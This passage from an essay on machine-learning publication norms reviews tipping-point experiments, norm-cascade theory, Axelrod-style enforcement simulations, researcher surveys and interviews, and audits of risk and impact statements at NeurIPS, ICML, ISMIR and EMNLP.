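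Friendships also change the result. In another of Granovetter's examples, a person will join once half the crowd has joined, and 48 people out of 100 have joined so far. She knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined. If she gives friends twice the weight of strangers, the share she perceives is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and she joins. But in computer simulations of the group with thresholds from 0 to 99, friendships usually stopped participation from spreading through the whole group, and the most common result was a single participant.

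The model probably exaggerates this fragility because the people in it follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group. Someone who occasionally acts before reaching her threshold can prompt people with higher thresholds to act when they otherwise would not have.

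### How large a committed minority must be

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a minority could overturn a group's established convention. They recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer randomly paired the members of a group and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both players typed a name for it at the same time, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Players saw only their own choice and their partner's, and did not know the group's size.

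Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added confederates who used a different name whatever their partners did. Confederates made up less than 25% of five groups and between 25% and 31% of the other five.

All five smaller minorities failed, with an average of only 6% of the ordinary players in their groups using the new name by the last round. All five larger minorities got most of the ordinary players to use it, with final adoption between 72% and 100%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%.

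Such a small difference can matter because players remember only a limited number of encounters, and the behaviour of these players fitted a memory of about 12 rounds. If a player uses whichever name she met more often in her last 12 rounds, the new name will be in the majority about once in 1,500 sets of 12 when the minority is 15%, and about once in 70 when it is 25%. Each player who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else. A larger minority gains converts faster than it loses them, whereas a small minority's converts return to the old name before enough others join them.

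Centola and colleagues say the 25% figure is not universal. In their model, longer memories raise the required share, although it stays well below half. A bias towards the old convention also raises it, but only slightly. The experiment does not support other theorists' prediction that 10% would be enough. Earlier observers of women in corporate leadership had suggested about 30%.

The experiment tested only ten groups and one kind of convention. The minority also had an important advantage, because nobody was committed to the old name. In machine learning, a minority promoting restraint faces researchers who consider openness a matter of principle and won't change their minds just because they keep meeting people who disagree.

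Also, any player in these groups could meet any other, whereas research communities are divided into subfields. If 10% of a field's researchers are committed to a new norm and all of them work in a subfield containing a third of the field's researchers, they make up 30% of that subfield and none of the rest. The norm might then take hold in that subfield while most of the field hardly encounters it, and a count of supporters across the whole field would not show this.

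### The life cycle of norms among states

Political scientists have found similar tipping points in the behaviour of governments. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of a successful norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation.

A norm emerges when the people who promote it, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade a first group of states to adopt it. These entrepreneurs usually need the support of an organisation, and they have to compete with existing norms. Henry Dunant, the Swiss banker who helped found the Red Cross, had to persuade military commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Once enough states have adopted the norm, it cascades through many of the rest. At this stage, governments respond to praise, ridicule and the conduct of other governments because they want to belong, to look legitimate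 and to think well of themselves. Once governments have internalised the norm, hardly anyone discusses whether to follow it.

Women's suffrage followed this pattern slowly. After the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, it took until 1930 for 20 states, about a third of the states that existed then, to give women the vote. Until then, every country that did so had faced strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About 48 more followed in the next 20 years, some without any domestic pressure. The campaign against anti-personnel land mines moved much faster. By May 1997, 60 states, about a third of the total, supported a ban, and 124 had joined the treaty by the end of that year.

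Finnemore and Sikkink infer that norms rarely reach a tipping point before about a third of states have adopted them. The resemblance to the 25% in the naming experiment is probably a coincidence. They acknowledge that nobody has a theory of why tipping occurs or a way to predict it, and historians can locate a tipping point only after a norm has spread. Many norms never reach one. The temperance campaign failed, although many of the people who organised it also organised the successful campaigns for women's suffrage and against slavery.

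Who adopts a norm matters as well as how many do. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm cannot properly achieve its purpose without it. For land mines, these were the countries that made or used them, and the support of France and Britain in 1997 may have helped start the cascade. A norm can still spread without some critical states, as this one did even though the United States refused to sign the treaty. The political scientist Petrova argues that the norms against land mines and cluster munitions spread partly because the great powers opposed them.

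Finnemore and Sikkink also explain why even a bad excuse can be evidence that a norm exists. When the United States kept its mines in South Korea, it explained why it needed them, which it would have had no reason to do if it had not recognised a norm against them. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that feels obliged to justify releasing a dangerous model has recognised a norm of restraint, even if its reasons are poor. A laboratory that falsely cites safety to keep a model private shows that other people accept safety as a reason. Neither excuse is much evidence of how many people follow the norm.

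The comparison is less encouraging in other respects. Finnemore and Sikkink report that norms spread more easily when they are clear and specific, and when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm that has an obvious cause. Campaigners against land mines could show photographs of the victims, but a published AI method may pass from person to person many times before it harms anyone. The norm "assess the risks before publishing" also leaves much more to judgement than "do not use land mines".

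### The cost of punishing

Ridiculing or blaming people who break a norm takes effort and can make enemies. Everyone benefits when somebody else enforces the norm, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. This is a second-order dilemma, because the original temptation to defect recurs as a temptation not to enforce the norm.

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated how norms take hold in a group. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt his program in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* and tested how reliable its results were. The program has 20 agents, and each gets regular chances to defect. When one defects, it gains 3 points and each of the other 19 loses 1. Each of the others has some chance of seeing the defection, and that chance varies from one occasion to the next. An agent that sees it may punish the defector, in which case the defector loses 9 points and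 the punisher loses 2.

An agent's boldness is the highest chance of being seen at which it will still defect, and its vengefulness is the probability that it will punish a defection it sees. After four rounds, the most successful agents each leave two copies of themselves and the least successful leave none, with a few random mutations.

If all 19 other agents punished every defection they saw, an agent would gain from defecting only when each of them had less than about a 1.8% chance of seeing it. But an agent that never punishes keeps the 2 points it would lose each time it punished, so vengefulness tends to fall over the generations. Boldness then rises, and the norm collapses.

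Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm of punishing anyone who sees a defection and fails to punish it. Shirkers now risk losing 9 points as well, and the agent that punishes one also loses 2. Axelrod ran this version five times, for 100 generations each, and the norm took hold every time. He concluded that metanorms could prevent defection if the starting conditions were favourable enough.

Galan and Izquierdo ran the same model 1,000 times for a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed because its success weakened enforcement. When boldness is very low, agents defect only when they are very unlikely to be seen. Other agents are then equally unlikely to notice who failed to punish, so forgiving a defection carries almost no penalty and vengefulness declines. By the time bolder agents appear,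 too few others still punish defection to sustain the norm.

When Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from defection from 3 points to 10, the norm became much more durable and held in almost all runs. Agents defected a little more often, which gave the others more opportunities to catch and punish those who had let a defection pass. A few defections can therefore help maintain a norm by giving agents more occasions to enforce it. This is close to Crootof's idea that people strengthen a norm by responding to those who break it. But the result depends on the model's assumption that agents who punish defectors are equally willing to punish those who let defections pass, and Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without that assumption.

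The norm collapsed quickly when they cut both what an agent loses by punishing a shirker and what the shirker loses to a tenth. They consider this version more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but seldom at those who didn't grumble. The results also depended on the rule by which successful agents reproduced, a detail Axelrod had no reason to think important. His simulation shows that a metanorm can protect a norm for some time under harsh penalties, but not that it will do so in general.

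People are more willing to punish than Axelrod's agents. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed this in public goods experiments published in 2000 and 2002. Each member of a small group decides how much money to put into a common fund, which the experimenter increases and divides equally. The group does best if everyone contributes fully, but each member earns more by contributing nothing. Contributions fell over time when players could not punish one another, but were much higher when players could pay to reduce one another's earnings, even if they would not meet again. Many people evidently dislike free riders enough to pay to punish them.

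That makes Crootof's reliance on critics more plausible than it would be if people acted only from self-interest. Some critics also gain readers and reputation from a public quarrel, so they may lose nothing by speaking up. But the people with the most to lose, such as a junior researcher in the laboratory concerned or a reviewer who may need its support later, are often the best placed to know that something is wrong. A metanorm would require the field to blame them for keeping quiet, which would be harsh and would usually fail, because outsiders rarely know who was aware of the problem.

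### How far the findings apply to publishing

In the naming experiment, players lost money if they were alone in using a new name for a face, but not once others used it too, so they wanted to match everyone else. A norm of discussing risks in papers is fairly similar, although following it takes some time and thought. Once readers and reviewers expect the discussion, leaving it out becomes awkward. As more researchers comply, the rest have more reason to do so.

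Each researcher who adopts a norm of withholding work makes restraint look more normal but also leaves more credit for those who defect. As the norm spreads, researchers who care mainly about their standing with colleagues may join, while those who care mainly about being first have more reason to leave. In threshold models like those described above, people become more willing to join as others do, so these models probably overestimate how far a norm of withholding will spread.

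Incomplete adoption also undermines some norms more than others. France could spare some victims by giving up land mines even if the United States did not, so the ban was worth having without the Americans. A norm of discussing risks is also worth having when some groups ignore it. But under a norm of withholding, the unilateralist's curse makes every group with the same result critical in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, because any one of them can publish it. Winning over a quarter or a third of the field may be enough to start a cascade, but the cascade can still miss a group that goes on to publish the result.

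Restraint in publishing is also harder to see than the choices made in these experiments. In public goods experiments, players learn what others contributed, and in the naming experiment a partner saw every choice immediately. When a researcher decides not to publish, colleagues usually see nothing, but a dangerous publication may attract attention from the whole field. People who judge by what they see will therefore underestimate how common restraint is. If Bicchieri and Xiao's finding carries over, that mistake will make them less willing to hold back themselves.

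Announcing a decision to withhold, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, makes compliance visible, though it may also tell rivals that a result is possible. Discussions of risk don't have this problem, since any reader of the published paper can see whether it includes one.

Readers can't see whether authors meant what they wrote. In the naming experiment, a player who typed the new name had fully adopted the convention, whatever she thought of it. The experiment shows how a minority can change what people do when the majority has practical reasons to follow, which is enough to explain how surface compliance spreads.

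Internalisation may need other processes. Finnemore and Sikkink point to professional training, which teaches doctors to value life and soldiers to sacrifice it for certain goals, and to habits formed through repeated behaviour. They also suggest that a change in procedure can gradually alter what people think is right, even if nobody intended it to. On that view, an author who at first writes a paragraph on misuse only because a conference requires it might later think about the risks without being asked, though she might equally just become faster at meeting the requirement.

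## Surveys and interviews: what researchers say about their obligations

A published paper rarely shows why its authors discussed the risks or left them out. Several teams have therefore asked researchers directly.

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Baobao Zhang and colleagues emailed a survey to 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 (17%) completed at least part of it. The survey closed eleven days before Crootof published her essay, while OpenAI was still withholding the full version of GPT-2.

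Most respondents (59%) agreed that machine learning institutions, including companies, governments and universities, should practise pre-publication review (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). Those who knew more about AI safety, or wanted it to have a higher priority, were more likely to agree.

Respondents also rated how openly researchers should share various parts of their work, on a six-step scale from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". Eighty-four percent chose the top step for a high-level description of the methods, but only 22% chose it for the trained model. Most thought researchers should be encouraged, but not required, to share code, training data and models. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly.

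Researchers can support both openness and review. If 59% want review and 84% want methods always shared, at least roughly 43% must hold both views. A review may well end in a decision to publish everything. If the decision is to hold something back, a laboratory can describe its methods and keep the model private, as OpenAI did, without breaking any rule that most respondents endorsed. The two views conflict only when describing the method is dangerous. The low figure for trained models, however, may reflect concerns about privacy or commercial value rather than misuse.

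Most of the researchers who received the email did not reply. Those who did were more likely to be academics and had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much researchers publish and how often others cite them. Support for review among those who didn't reply would have to be below about 48%, 11 points lower than among those who did, for the majority to disappear across all 3,030. The gap could be that large if people with no interest in ethics ignored the survey. However, the survey also covered immigration and forecasts of AI progress, and one respondent in ten won a $250 gift card, so it probably attracted some people who cared little about ethics.

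Respondents were also judging what institutions should do, so they could agree without delaying a paper of their own. Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring commitment when they asked about military work. In their survey, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. If their own organisation decided to do such work, 31% of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Even on a subject most of them felt strongly about, only a quarter expected to become the public critics Crootof relies on. These were predictions, but some researchers do act on such views. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on a Pentagon computer vision project, and Google did not renew the contract.

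The survey is best read as a baseline from 2019, when opinions were already changing. That year, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016, although the two surveys defined AI safety differently.

### Writing the first impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS began to require every submission to include a broader impact statement, a passage on the possible social consequences of the work. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, asked researchers how they had responded to the requirement. They circulated an anonymous questionnaire through mailing lists, chat groups and social media, and received 50 replies. About 37 came from people who had submitted a paper that year, when NeurIPS received more than 9,000 submissions. The sample is tiny, and people with strong opinions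 were probably more likely to answer.

Of those who had submitted a paper, 83.8% (31 people) wrote the statement with only their co-authors' help. The great majority spent less than two hours on it, and almost half did not find it challenging. A paper with no obvious application may need only a few sentences, so they did not necessarily neglect the task. But few consulted anyone who might have seen a danger that the co-authors had missed.

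Submitters had little incentive to do more. NeurIPS had announced that it would not reject papers solely because of their statements. More than three quarters of submitters believed that reviewers had ignored the statements, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. Even so, 43% were confident that their own statement met the requirement, perhaps because they thought almost any statement would.

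Some respondents were dismissive. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another called the statement one more burden on overworked researchers, and a third respondent expected authors to start copying from earlier papers. Others valued being made to think about the effects of their research. Respondents rejected "broader impact" as the right framing for the requirement by 56% to 44%, but 92% said that examples would have helped them. Examples could help conscientious authors get started, but could also make it easier for careless ones to write something acceptable quickly.

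### Reasons for not complying

Interviews give a fuller account of why researchers neglect consequences they say matter. For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI. All 20 said it was important to consider the unintended consequences of research, but none did so proactively. They thought about consequences when a grant application, ethics board or conference required it, or after something had gone wrong. Ten said they did not spend enough time on this, and four said they spent none.

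The interviewees all agreed that anticipating consequences is important, but the admissions of not doing it are more convincing. The recruitment email had told them that the interviewers wanted to help researchers anticipate consequences, so agreeing was the polite answer. Admitting neglect was mildly embarrassing, and people seldom invent embarrassing facts about themselves.

In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) studied people who release AI software outside universities and companies. They interviewed 11 developers, moderators and users of an open-source program for making deepfakes, videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. A 2019 study had found that 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography. The project publicly opposed this use, but anyone could download and change its code.

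Researchers and developers in these studies gave four kinds of reasons: disagreement, lack of skill or time, denial of responsibility, and indifference.

Disagreement was most explicit among the deepfake developers. Many treated it as beyond question that anyone may use a program for any purpose, a principle the free software movement calls "Freedom 0". The project's licence made this principle legally binding on later versions. Others argued that restraint was futile because the original face-swapping code had already spread and rival programs existed. One said, "this genie's out of the bottle." Some thought more deepfakes would do good by teaching the public not to trust every video.

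Critics can answer such arguments with evidence or by appealing to other values. One of the leaders who regretted having no control over how people used the software had helped to choose its licence. Developers also dismissed built-in restrictions as pointless because a programmer could remove them. But one participant thought that restrictions would stop many people who wanted the finished video and had no interest in how the program worked. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, ready-made code gives the most help to unskilled users like these. A project leader made the better objection that users would move to an unrestricted copy run by people with no ethical rules.

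Lack of skill or time was a more common problem among the academics. A new faculty member felt responsible but "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it". None of the 20 had used the existing tools for thinking about social effects, such as cards with discussion prompts. Students relied on their supervisors to notice problems, while several faculty members assumed that ethics courses had prepared the students, so each group could leave the task to the other. Many also said that stopping to consider consequences conflicted with the pressure to publish quickly. One professor said AI researchers could start a project and have a paper written within three months.

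Some researchers who wanted to warn others had no practical way to do so. Two interviewees discovered harmful effects only after their papers had appeared, and found they could not revise the papers without retracting them or adding substantial new work. Criticising people in this position may make them feel worse without helping them warn others.

Other researchers agreed that somebody should consider the harm but denied that it was their job. Do and colleagues found that some left it to other people, and some to their university's ethics board. Under American rules, these boards must protect study participants and may not consider a study's wider effects on society. Others thought that good intentions made harm unlikely, or that their work was too far from practical use. One language researcher said that anyone who wanted to generate fake news at scale probably wouldn't have chosen his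 group's model. None of those who argued this way could say at what stage their research would need checking. The deepfake developers argued that their program was only a tool, and that blaming its makers was like blaming a paint manufacturer for an offensive picture.

Researchers can sincerely support a norm and still deny responsibility. The review described in the 2019 survey was for work with "some chance of adverse impact". A researcher could favour it and still believe that none of her own publications belonged in that category.

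Indifference is the hardest reason to detect, because few people admit to it and those who don't care are unlikely to volunteer for an interview about ethics. None of Do and colleagues' participants said that they ignored consequences altogether, though three described colleagues who did. The nearest case is a leader of the deepfake project, who sometimes learned from crash reports that people were using the program to make pornography. He needed the reports to improve the software, so he tried not to read those details. He was not wholly indifferent, since he discouraged such uses, but fixing the program mattered more to him.

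In a talk about the deepfake study, the technologist Coraline Ada Ehmke asked whether the developers' justifications were "comforting fictions". An interviewer can't easily tell whether the reason someone gives for their behaviour is the real one or an excuse they came up with afterwards.

### How interviewees responded to criticism

Both sets of interviews include people who changed course after outsiders objected. One doctoral student told Do and colleagues that she changed research topics because comments on Reddit had raised a problem with her project that she hadn't considered. Another spent nights repairing a system and replying to critics on Twitter, and eventually issued a public disclaimer. Of the 20 researchers, 18 said their work had had unintended consequences, and 13 of them said the experience had affected later decisions, such as whether to continue a project.

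Criticism worked for the two students mainly by making them aware of something they hadn't known. That supports Crootof's view that criticism can improve conduct, but it is poor evidence that they internalised the norms. Even after such experiences, none of the 20 had made a habit of looking for problems in advance.

The deepfake project responded to pressure on its reputation. After media reports associated it with non-consensual pornography, Google removed it from search results and GitHub, the website that hosted its code, put it behind a login page. One leader said the project issued its public statements on ethics in response. It also adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would remove the login page, and its moderators banned people who asked for help making pornography. Another leader remembered the ethical statement differently, as something they had all happened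 to agree on.

Outside pressure thus helped to produce a written norm and some enforcement, while the program stayed available for any use. One leader, asked how he would feel about a use he disagreed with, replied, "I don't think I'd feel particularly bad about it", but added that it would bother him if the video went viral with the project's name attached. Concern for reputation can evidently influence people who feel little responsibility for harm, but mostly in behaviour that outsiders can connect with them. The pressure was also uneven. The leaders complained that a rival project linked directly to a pornography site and had apparently not faced the same restrictions. Google and GitHub could do more than ridicule the developers, because the project depended on them to reach its users.

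### Ideals and conduct in other sciences

The gap between what researchers endorse and what they do also exists outside computer science. In the 1940s the sociologist Robert Merton described an ethos in which scientists share their findings, judge claims on their merits, put knowledge before personal gain and test every claim. *Normative dissonance in science* (Anderson, Martinson and De Vries, 2007) surveyed 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. It compared support for such ideals with support for opposing "counternorms", such as secrecy and self-interest.

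The scientists endorsed the ideals, but on average they thought other scientists' behaviour fitted the counternorms better than the ideals. Those who described their fields as competitive saw more counternormative behaviour. The respondents may have judged their colleagues too harshly, since bad conduct attracts more attention than good. They may also have described in others what they were reluctant to report about themselves. Do and colleagues' interviewees similarly found it easier to describe colleagues who ignored social consequences.

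Bicchieri and Xiao's finding suggests that the perception, even if wrong, could make researchers less willing to hold back. Publishing surveys like the 2019 one might correct mistaken beliefs about what colleagues approve of, but not about what they do.

*Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* found that only a small majority of researchers showed commitment to the ideals of sharing findings, judging claims on merit and testing them sceptically. A small majority also said that researchers should change their interests to obtain funding.

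### Attitudes to reproducibility, 2022 to 2024

Finding out whether a norm is spreading takes more than one survey. In *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) asked 149 researchers in 2022 and 149 in 2024 the same questions about reproducibility, which is whether other people can repeat an experiment and get the same result. Both groups had the same proportions of students and of specialists in language processing and machine learning. The study didn't follow the same individuals, so its results can show change in the community but not how anyone changed their mind. Reproducibility is part of the openness norm, and several conferences already promoted it with checklists or guidelines.

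By 2024, 97% of respondents thought that work in their field should be easy to reproduce, but only 9% were happy with how the field handled reproducibility. No single question about views or practice showed a statistically significant change over the two years, so Thomson and colleagues also grouped the answers by theme. Awareness of the issue and attempts to repeat experiments had risen significantly, but steps to make one's own work easier to repeat had not. The share of respondents who said they always released their data fell by 6 percentage points, and the share who had commented on reproducibility as reviewers fell by about 10, though neither fall was significant by itself.

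Almost all respondents approved of this norm, but practice still lagged behind it. Thomson and colleagues suspect that constraints, mainly time and money, hold researchers back more than unwillingness does. Of the respondents, 64% said they would submit more studies repeating earlier work if conferences reserved places for such studies. This is another prediction about their own behaviour, but a conference could test it by reserving places and measuring whether submissions rise.

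Younger researchers reported releasing code more often. Among doctoral students, 86% said they always or frequently released the code for their models, compared with 66% of those who had finished their doctorates 10 to 15 years earlier. The older group had only about 15 people, and the gap may reflect seniority more than generation. If the difference is generational, the norm may be spreading largely as new researchers who learned it in training enter the field. Researchers used to releasing code might also find it harder to accept a norm of withholding it.

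Thomson and colleagues also compared the survey answers with a review of papers from a leading language-processing conference between 2022 and 2024. Of the 108 respondents who had recently run a human evaluation, in which people judge a system's output, 65 (60%) said they normally included one when they reported automatic scores. Of the 115 reviewed papers that reported an evaluation, only 21 (18%) included a human one. The respondents did not necessarily write these papers, and researchers who care about good evaluation were probably more likely to answer the survey. Even so, anyone who relied on the survey alone could have thought the practice about three times as common as it was in the published papers.

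## Audits of papers: what authors write about risk

Researchers can exaggerate in a survey, but anyone can check what their papers contain. In 2018 a group of computer scientists proposed using peer review to make authors discuss the harm their work might do. Several conferences later introduced similar rules, which allowed auditors to count how many authors complied.

Computing papers regularly advertised their benefits to society and almost never mentioned harms when Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues wrote *It's Time to Do Something* (2021). They liken this to a medical literature that reports what each treatment cures and omits the side effects. They wanted reviewers to insist that papers and grant applications consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", and support their claims with earlier research or reputable journalism. As a first test of what was reasonable,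 they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. This test is easy to apply, but it misses harms that journalists don't yet know about, such as a new kind of misuse that a paper's authors are the first to notice.

Hecht and colleagues thought that if a project seemed likely to do more harm than good, authors should describe technologies or policies that could offset the harm. If authors could not, a grant application for the project should face severe criticism. Hecht and colleagues thought conferences should still publish a paper on such a project, but a researcher who kept choosing harmful projects should find it harder to get a job or promotion, as a plagiarist does. The norm is therefore about disclosing risks and choosing projects, and it would not have kept GPT-2 or any other finished work from the public.

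Hecht and colleagues told reviewers that in many fields they could start applying the norm to the next paper they reviewed, without waiting for a conference to change its rules. If enough reviewers had done so, the norm would have spread roughly as Crootof expected, through researchers criticising one another's work. Hecht and colleagues also predicted that some authors would reuse stock phrases, but argued that even those would be better than saying nothing.

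### Rules at the main conferences

In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to include a broader impact statement covering both good and bad consequences of their work. The statement did not count towards the page limit. Authors whose work was very theoretical, or had no particular application, could write that a statement was not applicable.

A year later the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist, explaining that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. One question was whether the authors had discussed potential negative societal impacts. They could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, and NeurIPS would not reject a paper for omitting it. The discussion now counted towards the page limit, but authors received an extra page for this and other new requirements. By 2023 the question began, "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper".

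ICML, by contrast, introduced a rule that every paper must include a separate impact statement, as Jessica Hullman describes in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024). Authors with little to add could use text supplied by ICML to state that their work has many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The organisers told authors to consider first whether anything needed discussion, but an author in a hurry could meet the rule by pasting in the two supplied sentences.

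The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences cover natural language processing (NLP), introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2020, and one of its conferences added questions about ethics in 2021. ACL's shared reviewing system then combined reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society in a single Responsible NLP Checklist, which it revised for 2024. EMNLP, another ACL conference, published the completed checklists of its accepted papers in 2025, and the authors apparently knew beforehand that it would.

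### The compulsory statements of 2020

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the NeurIPS 2020 proceedings. They treated any statement of more than 60 words as an attempt to comply and read the 361 shorter ones. They concluded that 185 papers, about 10%, had effectively opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable". That count includes 45 of the 74 short statements they found ambiguous. Counting none of the 74 as opt-outs would lower the rate to 7%, and counting all of them would raise it to 11%.

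The opt-out rate varied greatly by subject. Authors opted out in 25% of theory papers and 24% of optimisation papers, compared with 2% of papers on applications and 1% of those on the social aspects of machine learning. Theory and optimisation made up about a sixth of the papers and more than 40% of the opt-outs. Many of these authors were probably right to opt out. Someone who has proved that an algorithm converges slightly faster than previously known may have nothing specific to say about society, and the rule did not require her to invent something. It is more surprising that three quarters of theory papers included a statement.

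The median statement was 138 words long, and the mean was 169, or about seven sentences. NeurIPS gave authors an example that was not much longer, at 191 words. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on analysing such questions, whereas most research groups have nobody to assign to them.

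Ashurst and colleagues also counted words to see whether authors favoured good consequences over bad ones. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Synonyms of "strength" appeared about twice as often as synonyms of "limitation". The method is crude, since an author can describe a harm, such as government surveillance, without using any synonym of "negative". But Nanayakkara and colleagues closely read a sample of 300 of the statements and also found that some authors left out harms, denied there were any or mentioned them only briefly. Bias came up in 24% of that sample and privacy in 19%, but effects on jobs in only 6%.

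Some authors may have misunderstood the task, because funding agencies also ask for "broader impacts" and often want to hear about benefits. A few discussed only effects on their own technical field, and some considered only immediate consequences, such as those within six months. These authors were trying to comply with a norm that NeurIPS had explained poorly, so better guidance would probably have helped them more than criticism.

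### When authors could leave the discussion out

*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara et al., 2022) studied the first papers NeurIPS published under the looser rule. The researchers searched the 2021 papers and their appendices for five phrases, such as "societal impact" and "negative impact", and found statements in 768 papers, or 32.9%. They then read 12 of the other 1,566 papers to check for missed statements, and found no discussion of societal impact.

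Twelve papers are a weak check, because if 22% of those 1,566 papers did contain a discussion, a random sample of 12 would still include none of them about one time in 20. The true share of papers with a discussion could therefore plausibly be as high as 48%. That is still just over half of the 90% who wrote something the year before, so many authors had probably written their 2020 statements only because NeurIPS required them, and one year of the rule had not made it a habit. The page limit may have discouraged others, since they could use the extra page for something else.

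Liu and colleagues also read a random sample of 231 statements. Although the conference's guidelines asked authors to discuss ways of reducing any harm they identified, only 26 statements (11%) proposed one, and 5 (2.2%) described one that the authors had already put into practice. If the sample is typical, fewer than 4% of all the papers that year proposed a remedy. In one of the five, the authors said that training their kind of model significantly harmed the environment, and they offered an algorithm that needed much less computing. Hecht and colleagues hoped for this sort of change, although researchers have other good reasons to want a more efficient algorithm.

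Many authors attributed potential harm to causes outside their control. In 33 statements (14%), they attributed it to malicious users, and in 41 (18%), to people using the method in the wrong setting or for the wrong purpose. Some told practitioners to take care without saying what to look out for. In 18 statements (7.8%), authors wrote that theoretical work has no effect on society.

Other authors argued that their paper shared its subfield's risks and added no new ones. This can be a fair answer for an incremental paper, as Partnership on AI accepted. It becomes an evasion when all authors in the subfield give the same answer and no paper discusses those risks more fully.

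Music AI researchers used optional statements about as rarely. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) studied ISMIR, a conference on analysing and retrieving music by computer, which offers authors an extra page for ethics. In 2024, 37 of 133 papers (28%) included an ethics statement. Eight of these did little more than mention ethics board approval, describe the data or deny that there were any issues, which left 29 papers (22%) with a real discussion.

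At NIME, a conference on new musical instruments where a statement is compulsory, 49 of the 50 AI-related papers from 2024 and 2025 had one. Most kept closely to the wording of the guidelines, which ask about funding sources, conflicts of interest and participants' consent, but not specifically about misuse or harm to society.

Barnett and colleagues also examined 25 prominent papers on generating music, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen had an ethics statement, but only two discussed possible copyright infringement, compared with 13 of the 29 fuller statements at ISMIR. Barnett and colleagues suggest that companies are wary of even acknowledging the problem. The numbers are small, but authors may well be less frank about harms that could get their employer sued.

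### When authors had to answer a question about risk

A checklist requires authors to say whether their paper discusses risks. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the checklists of 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025, 1,809 in the main track and 1,405 in Findings, a second track for accepted papers with a narrower contribution or less thorough tests. Each checklist has 23 questions, which gives 73,922 answers. (One passage gives the number of papers as 3,124, but only 3,214 fits these totals.) Jinnath and Zhao used a language model to extract the answers and found three errors in the 2,911 items they checked by hand.

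One question was, "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" In the main track, 53% of authors dismissed it. Jinnath and Zhao mention 223 "no" answers, about 12% of the papers, so most of the 53% presumably chose "not applicable".

Authors who answer "no" admit that their paper doesn't discuss its risks, while those who answer "not applicable" imply that there was nothing to discuss. Either answer may be justified, but 53% is a lot of authors to give one or the other in a field whose methods are often close to practical use. Jinnath and Zhao call the result evidence of surface compliance, but an author who answers "no" has not pretended to comply. Surface compliance is more likely among the 47% who said they had discussed risks. Jinnath and Zhao did not check those discussions systematically, though they noticed that some authors cited a limitations section that covered only technical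 details.

The checklist also asks authors to explain most "no" answers. In the main track, Jinnath and Zhao judged 44.9% of these explanations inadequate because they contained ten words or fewer, and 213 were blank. They acknowledge that a word count is a rough test. A seven-word explanation such as "The paper proves a theorem about grammars" may be all that a reader needs.

Authors who said they had not discussed risks left the explanation blank 17.1% of the time, the highest rate for any question. The rate was 3.1% for the question about using AI assistants. Authors may have thought that unexplained use of a chatbot would damage their reputation more than a missing discussion of risk.

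Many checklists contained contradictory answers. For example, an author might answer that the study had no human participants, then that an ethics board had approved collecting data from them. Such contradictions suggest haste more than bad faith. The paper's abstract reports them in 6% of all checklists, but its detailed results give 281 checklists (15.5%) in the main track and 18.1% in Findings. The detailed figures are more reliable because they include counts for each part of the checklist.

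### Why the three audits do not show a trend

| | NeurIPS 2020 | NeurIPS 2021 | EMNLP 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Statement compulsory, but "not applicable" allowed | Discussion encouraged, but omission allowed | Answer on the checklist compulsory, but "no" and "not applicable" allowed |
| Papers | 1,898 | 2,334 | 3,214 |
| Method | Auditors classified the statements | Auditors searched for key phrases | Auditors collected authors' answers |
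| Papers with some discussion | 90% | 32.9% | 47% of the main track, according to the authors |
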